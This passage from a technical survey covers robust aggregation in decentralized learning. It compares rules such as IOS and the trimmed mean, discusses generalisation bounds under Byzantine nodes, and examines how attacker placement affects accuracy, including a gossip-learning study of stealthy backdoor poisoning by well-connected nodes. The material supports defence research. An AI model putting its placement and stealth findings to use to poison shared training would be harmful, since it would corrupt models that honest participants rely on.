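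$$\text{weighted mean: } \Theta(\delta^2\xi^2), \qquad \text{best robust rule: } \Theta(\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2).$$

The second limit covers rules that return the honest value whenever all honest inputs agree and form a majority. Iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which repeatedly removes the message farthest from the average of the rest, reaches this limit if few neighbours are poisoned and the honest nodes are well connected. The trimmed mean does not reach it, because it can in effect give some honest nodes more weight than others.

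The weighted mean therefore has the better rate when poisoned nodes are rarer in the network than in some honest node's neighbourhood. The reverse case favours the robust rule. Suppose ten honest nodes are all connected to one another, and a single link joins one of them to a cluster of three poisoned nodes. Poisoned nodes then make up 3/13 (23%) of the network but at most 1/11 (9%) of any honest node's neighbourhood.

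Peng and colleagues tested three ten-node networks, each with one node that flipped its labels. In the "two-castle" graph, the global share is 1/10 and the local share is 1/9. When each node held different classes, the weighted mean was among the most accurate rules, which they take as support for the theory. But the square of the global share is only 19% smaller than the square of the local share, and both limits leave out constant factors, so the theory does not predict which rule should be most accurate here. When the data were mildly heterogeneous, IOS and another robust rule, FABA, were the most accurate.

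The line graph is a clearer test because the poisoned node separates the honest ones into two groups. When every node held different classes, the accuracy of the trimmed mean, IOS and three other robust rules fell sharply, and the weighted mean did best. This is probably because the poisoned node still passes on what it has learned from each side, so a rule that discards its messages blocks the false labels but also cuts the two honest groups off from each other. When the data were similar on all nodes, each node could learn well from its own data, and all the rules came close to the accuracy without an attack.

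A Byzantine node in the same position could send anything, and the weighted mean would not protect against it. The measured accuracies come from one fixed way of flipping labels, so they are attack bounds even for label poisoning. The theory's matching lower limits hold only for the hardest network with given numbers of honest and poisoned neighbours.

### The graph's effect on new data

All these limits concern training data or the distance between models. Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, bound the generalisation error of the average of the honest models. If no gradient is longer than $M$ and the loss is strongly convex, this error after long training is at most of order

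$$\frac{M^2}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{hm} + \rho h + \chi\sqrt{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the number of honest nodes and $m$ the number of examples each holds. A robust rule approximates some weighted average of the honest models a node can see. The constant $\rho$ measures the error of this approximation relative to the distance of the farthest honest model, and $\chi$ measures how unbalanced the weights are.

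When some nodes are Byzantine, $\rho$ and $\chi$ depend on the graph, and their terms do not shrink as the nodes collect more examples. If there are no Byzantine nodes and the weights are balanced, both constants are zero and the formula does not depend on the graph.

The graph drops out only because $M$ is a fixed limit on the gradients. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, replace this assumption with limits on the noise and heterogeneity of the gradients. The graph then matters even without an attack, since nodes in a sparse network disagree more during training, and this increases the bound. The part of the bound caused by Byzantine nodes becomes

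$$(4\rho^2 h + \chi^2)(\sigma^2 + G^2)$$

up to a constant, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise and $G^2$ the heterogeneity. This bound assumes a strongly convex loss and a model that fits the honest nodes' distributions perfectly.

Both analyses place a very restrictive condition on $\rho$. In a fully connected network using IOS, $\rho$ is the number of Byzantine nodes divided by the number of honest ones, and it must be smaller than $1/(8\sqrt{h})$. One Byzantine node therefore requires more than 64 honest nodes, and two require more than 256. The experiments in both papers use eight honest nodes and two Byzantine ones, usually in graphs that are not even fully connected. Gaucher and colleagues criticise the same condition in a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues, from which Ye and Ling take their definition of robustness. Under this condition, the tolerable share of Byzantine nodes shrinks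 as the network grows, whereas CS₊ tolerates a fifth in a fully connected network of any size.

The size of the bound is also probably far from optimal. With IOS in a fully connected network, $\rho h$ is the number of Byzantine nodes. For one Byzantine node among 100, it equals 1, while the corresponding term in the server-based ceiling by Boudou and colleagues is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Some of the difference could arise because Byzantine nodes can send conflicting messages to different neighbours, but neither Ye and Ling nor Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound that would show how much.

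Ye and colleagues also ask when an honest node would do better to train alone. A node that ignores its neighbours is safe from them, but it learns only from its own $m$ examples, which may not represent the whole network's data. If all honest nodes draw from the same distribution and have plenty of data, the bounds favour training alone. In the threshold example, an honest node that stays at 0 keeps its accuracy of 97.7%. If the data differ greatly and each node has few examples, the bounds favour cooperation. Comparing upper bounds cannot establish which choice is better, but an experiment on digits also favoured cooperation when the nodes had very different data. A node that trained alone had a much larger generalisation error than the cooperating nodes, even though two of the ten nodes were Byzantine.

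### Where the attackers sit

The positions of the stubborn nodes matter once the honest nodes keep training as well as averaging. In the first threshold calculation, the honest nodes only averaged, so position made no difference in the end. Suppose that in each round every honest node takes a gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss $\tfrac12 t^2$, which pulls it towards 0, and then averages with its neighbours using balanced weights. Two stubborn nodes send the value 2 in every round. On a line, each link has weight one third.

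| Positions of the two stubborn nodes | Final honest thresholds | Average accuracy of honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side at one end of a line | 0.04 to 1.26 | 91.5% |
| Third from each end of a line | 1.05 to 1.40 | 66.7% |
| Anywhere in a fully connected network | 1.43 | 59.8% |

On the line, the average accuracy loss is 6.2 points when the two attackers are at one end and 31.0 points when they are placed so that every honest node is within two links of an attacker. At the end of the line, together they have only one honest neighbour, and their influence weakens with each further link. The fully connected network is the worst of the three because plain averaging lets the attackers influence every honest node directly, although a robust rule could benefit from the additional honest neighbours.

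*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) measures how the placement of corrupted nodes affects accuracy in simulated networks of 150 nodes, 45 of them corrupted. Each node trained a logistic regression model on 250 images of digits and sent parts of the model to its neighbours. The corrupted nodes, which planted a backdoor, were either chosen at random or were those with the most neighbours. Average accuracy on clean test images differed between the two placements by 6% in a network where nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, and by 38% in a network with a few highly connected hubs.

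The attackers in this study tried to preserve accuracy on clean images so that the backdoor would go unnoticed. The drop in accuracy was a side effect, and an attack designed to reduce accuracy might do more damage from the same positions. A larger number of attackers could also make up for less well-connected positions. When nodes were often offline, 40 attackers at random positions in the hub network planted the backdoor slightly more effectively than 20 attackers at the hubs.

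The study compares two methods of choosing 45 nodes out of 150, but there are about $4 \times 10^{38}$ possible choices, and a worst-case claim has to cover every attack possible from each of them. Symmetry sometimes reduces the number of placements to check. In a fully connected network where all honest nodes have similar data, all placements are equivalent, and the 45 possible pairs on a line of ten nodes reduce to 25 because the line looks the same from both ends. Irregular networks allow few such reductions. Gaucher and colleagues describe each placement only by $b$ and $\lambda_2$, which avoids listing placements, but the worst placement still has to satisfy their condition. They leave open which nodes an attacker should corrupt in a specific graph.

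None of these works proves a tight bound on test accuracy for a given graph. The 46.6-point figure for plain averaging is exact, but its proof assumes a known test distribution, a limit on what nodes may send, and no further training by honest nodes. If honest nodes kept training, even the ten-node line would need a separate worst-case calculation for each of its 25 placements.
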